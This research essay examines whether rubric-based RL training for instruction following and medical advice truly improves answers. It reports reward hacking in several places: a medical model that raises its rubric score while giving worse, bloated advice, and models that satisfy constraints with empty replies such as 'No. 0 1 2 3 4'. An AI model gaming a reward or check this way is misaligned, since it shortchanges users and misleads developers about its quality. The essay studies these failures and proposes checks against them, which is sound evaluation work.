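*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine but attributes it to the usual reward, a weighted sum of the criteria. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this reward raised its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, about whether the response made the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model responded with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

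When a reward adds up the scores on separate criteria, a response can make up for missing an important one by meeting several easy ones. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore increase its reward by leaving out that advice and naming an extra item.

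They then kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only when a response met a whole group of related criteria. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the responses 42% shorter under the ordinary sum raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone does not explain the loss.

The way criteria add up is probably only part of the explanation. One version put all the criteria into a single group and added clauses naming unacceptable failures. This left no separate scores to add up, much as in RIFL's all-or-nothing reward, but the score reached only 36.9, 17 points below the untrained model's. Grouping stops a model from making up for a failed important criterion by meeting easy ones, but it can't penalise a failure that no criterion or clause mentions.

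RIFL's reward prevents such trades, but the ComplexConstraints training in principle allows them because it rewards the fraction of criteria met.

### How far this applies to instruction following

Both medical experiments trained on RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. Instruction-following rubrics contain more limits and prohibitions. All four criteria for the song list restrict the response, and a model that padded the list to 30 songs would fail. AdvancedIF's hiking rubric allows five to eight hikes with one to three paragraphs each, so extra material is as likely to break a criterion as to meet one. The benchmark's standard types of instruction also include negative constraints and length limits. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't report how many criteria restrict the response, but the dataset is public, so other researchers could sort its criteria the way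 Mahmoud and colleagues sorted theirs.

Human authors may also be better at writing prohibitions. On RubricBench's safety prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that judges chose the better response only 25% to 30% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, but more than 90% of the time with expert rubrics, which stated when a model should refuse.

The reversal also depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate models for four kinds of prompt and had two judges without a rubric compare each model with its untrained version. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

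| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges favoured the trained model in both dialogue and writing, and instruction-following prompts are probably more like those than like medicine. The paper does not establish why writing improved.

In the science row, one rubric-free judge almost always preferred the trained model, while the other nearly always preferred the untrained one. A developer who used only one of these judges would have reached a confident conclusion that the other contradicts.

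The judges' instructions can also affect the result. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the shorter responses of the untrained model.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 407 of 718 prompts (57%). They link the weaker effect to HealthBench's rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the rubrics can't explain the rubric-free verdicts, because those judges never saw them and the model had not trained on them. A more likely reason is that the responses to these prompts grew by only two-thirds.

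#### The opposite failure

Rubrics made mostly of constraints carry a different risk, which is that a response can satisfy them and still be a poor answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full marks for satisfying the constraint. The answer's quality was rated 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the constraint. A program checked the constraint, so the full marks were not due to verifier error.

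Training on such checks makes this more common. *LIFT* trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on constraints that a program could check, and the model's median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. By the end, 38% of its answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Training on the paper's own dataset, which also tests content, produced no such answers. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, shows an over-trained model's output that repeats a few unrelated words in bold.

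The medical models wrote too much and these models wrote too little because each reward left out something the user needed. Training on rubric scores doesn't always cause either problem. When Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on rubric scores, its validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and its responses became a third shorter, although its gains on other tests were not statistically significant.

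AdvancedIF should catch some answers that lack substance, because its rubrics also cover content. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking* reports results that partly test this. In its experiments, training five models on programmatic checks raised the average share of IFBench prompts they passed from 27.0% to 44.9%, but lowered their average quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0. The table shows the share of AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts on which the same models met every criterion.

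| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7% | 28.4% |

Four of the scores fell or hardly moved, so AdvancedIF scores were much harder to inflate than scores on the programmatic checks. But Qwen3-4B with reasoning gained 3.5 points while the quality of its IFBench answers fell. This shows that a model can gain on AdvancedIF while its answers get worse elsewhere, though it isn't a direct reversal like the medical one because the quality ratings come from different prompts.

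### Evidence that the gains are real

RIFL and the ComplexConstraints training both improved scores on prompts the models had not trained on. RIFL started from Llama 4 Maverick, while Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 ComplexConstraints prompts.

| Benchmark | RIFL, before | RIFL, after | ComplexConstraints, before | ComplexConstraints, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 51.4 | 58.1 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
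| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 | – | – |
| Arena Hard v0.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | – | – |
| Arena Hard v2.0 | 30.9 | 31.7 | – | – |

The AdvancedIF gains of 6.7 and 8.4 points are too large to be due to chance in which prompts the benchmark contains. If we treat the scores before and after training as independent, the 95% interval for each gain is about ±3.5 points. On MultiChallenge, which has only 273 conversations, the interval is about ±8 points. The ComplexConstraints gain of 10.1 points on MultiChallenge exceeds that margin, but RIFL's gain of 2.9 points, or about eight conversations, could be chance.

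These intervals don't cover variation between training runs. Each team reports a single run, and a second with a different random seed might have gained more or less. Mehta and colleagues therefore ask readers to trust the rough size of their gains more than the exact values.

The Arena Hard results are the best evidence that RIFL avoided the reversal seen in the trained medical model, which lost most of its rubric-free comparisons. In Arena Hard, a language model compares each response with one from a fixed opponent, without an expert rubric for the prompt. RIFL's win rate rose by 4 points on the older version and by 0.8 on the newer one, though the smaller gain may mean no change. The judge may also favour longer responses, and He and colleagues don't report whether RIFL's responses became longer.

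IFEval adds little. Maverick was already close to 90% before the training, so the benchmark could reveal a loss but hardly any gain.

The ComplexConstraints results have a different strength, which is that several of the largest gains came in conversations even though the training prompts had only one turn. On the part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model keeps following early instructions, the score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Surge AI describes a user who asks for replies of no more than three sentences and, eight turns later, wants a complete camera set-up for photographing the Milky Way. The untrained model wrote five sentences in all four runs, while the trained model covered the equipment, settings, composition and shutter technique in three.

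In another case, a user thought the volcano Olympus Mons was on Venus. The untrained model went along with the mistake, while the trained one corrected it and still designed the weapon the user wanted for a game. Users would notice both improvements. But Surge AI chose the examples, and nobody has published a rubric-free comparison of the two models. Mehta and colleagues read some pairs of responses and found no systematic decline in quality, but they give no counts.

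### Who wrote the tests

A gain is more convincing if the people who wrote the test had nothing to do with the training. Surge AI warns that prompts held back from a training set are weak evidence, because they share authors, task templates and a judge with the training prompts. It therefore gives less weight to its own held-out result, where the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, than to its results on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge.

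The argument also applies to AdvancedIF. Mehta and colleagues say the benchmark was "designed independently with different rubric authors", although Surge supplied its prompts and rubrics. Surge's post calls it a benchmark "we helped the Meta Superintelligence team build". The AdvancedIF preprint by He and colleagues names Surge, but the later conference version does not, so someone who reads only that version would miss the connection.

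The claim may be partly true, because Meta's researchers could have decided what the benchmark should cover, and different Surge experts could have written the two sets of rubrics. But experts at one company may share guidelines, reviewers and habits, such as how finely they split a request, and a model could learn to satisfy those habits. AdvancedIF therefore tests whether the ComplexConstraints gain extends to new prompts and conversations, but not whether it extends to rubrics written by unrelated authors.

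RIFL's training is even closer to its test. According to the preprint, Surge supplied RIFL's training prompts, the expert rubrics used to train its rubric generator, and the benchmark. When Mehta and colleagues compare their 8.4-point gain with RIFL's 6.7, they call AdvancedIF "in-distribution" for RIFL and out-of-distribution for their own method. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, since Surge had a part in both. The two methods also started from very different models.

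MultiChallenge comes from a different team, so it is the more independent test for both methods, but it still uses a language model and rubrics for grading. If rubrics generally don't cover some kind of failure, such as an unpleasant style or an unreliable fact, a model could score higher on both benchmarks without improving in that respect.

### Four checks on a claimed gain

Developers can do more to show that a gain in score means the model serves the user's intent better. The table lists four checks and shows how far each method has been tested against them.

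| Check | RIFL | ComplexConstraints training |
|---|---|---|
| Another verifier | Yes, o3-mini | Yes, o3-mini |
| Rubric-free comparison by people | No, only by models | No, only an informal reading |
| New rubrics for the same prompts | No | No |
| Tests by unrelated authors | MultiChallenge, IFEval, Arena Hard | MultiChallenge |

The easiest check is to grade the saved responses again with a verifier that wasn't used in training, ideally one from another company. If the gain disappears, the model probably learned to exploit its training verifier's mistakes. If it remains, the verdicts are more credible, but the rubric may still omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-verifier model kept its gain under this check in medicine but then lost the rubric-free comparison.

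A developer should also say which verifier supplied the reward, because a gain achieved with one may not be repeatable with another. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and science rubrics with five different judges as verifiers, and the choice of judge alone made the final scores vary substantially. Simply averaging the judges' scores during training did no better than using the best judge alone.

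People who have not seen the rubric should then compare the trained and untrained models' responses to the same prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. If they prefer the trained model, the gain probably reaches users. If they prefer the untrained model despite its lower score, the rubric is missing something, and their reasons should help identify it. If they have no preference, the higher score may reflect details that users don't care about. With 200 pairs, a 60% preference for one model has a 95% interval of about ±7 points, so a study of this size can detect a clear difference.

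People making these comparisons overlook violations, especially in long conversations, and may choose a pleasant response that breaks a rule they forgot to check. They need the whole conversation and enough time to read it. When they prefer the response with the lower rubric score, the developer can show them the broken rule and ask whether it changes their mind. If it doesn't, the constraint may matter less to users than an all-or-nothing rubric implies.

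New rubrics for the same prompts would show whether the gain depends on one particular list of criteria. Another expert should write them without seeing the old rubrics or any responses, and the same verifier should grade both models. The new rubrics may be stricter and lower both scores, so the comparison should use the difference between the models. If a gain of 8 points under the old rubrics shrinks to 2 under the new ones, most of it depended on how the first expert divided up the request.

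The medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are an extreme case. Scores for the same responses rose 5.5 points under one set of criteria and fell 28 under the other. Some disagreement was to be expected because the two sets had different purposes, but a developer who used only the first would have reported an improvement. The experts who write the old and new rubrics can also overlook the same failure. They probably have if both rubrics show a gain but people still prefer the untrained model.

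The last check is a test written by people who had no connection to the training data, preferably one that doesn't use rubrics. A gain there suggests that the model has learned a general skill. No change could mean that the gain is specific to one company's prompts and rubrics, or that the test is too easy to show an improvement, as with IFEval. A loss would show that training made the model worse at something the original benchmark didn't measure. Developers should choose the tests in advance and publish all the results, because a model evaluated on enough tests will do better on some of them by chance.

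Ai2's IFBench would be a useful additional test of both methods, since models the size of Qwen3-4B have plenty of room to improve on it. Neither team reports an IFBench score for its trained model. A higher score would show that the training helps with unfamiliar constraints that are graded without a language model. People would still need to read the answers, because a useless one such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would pass.
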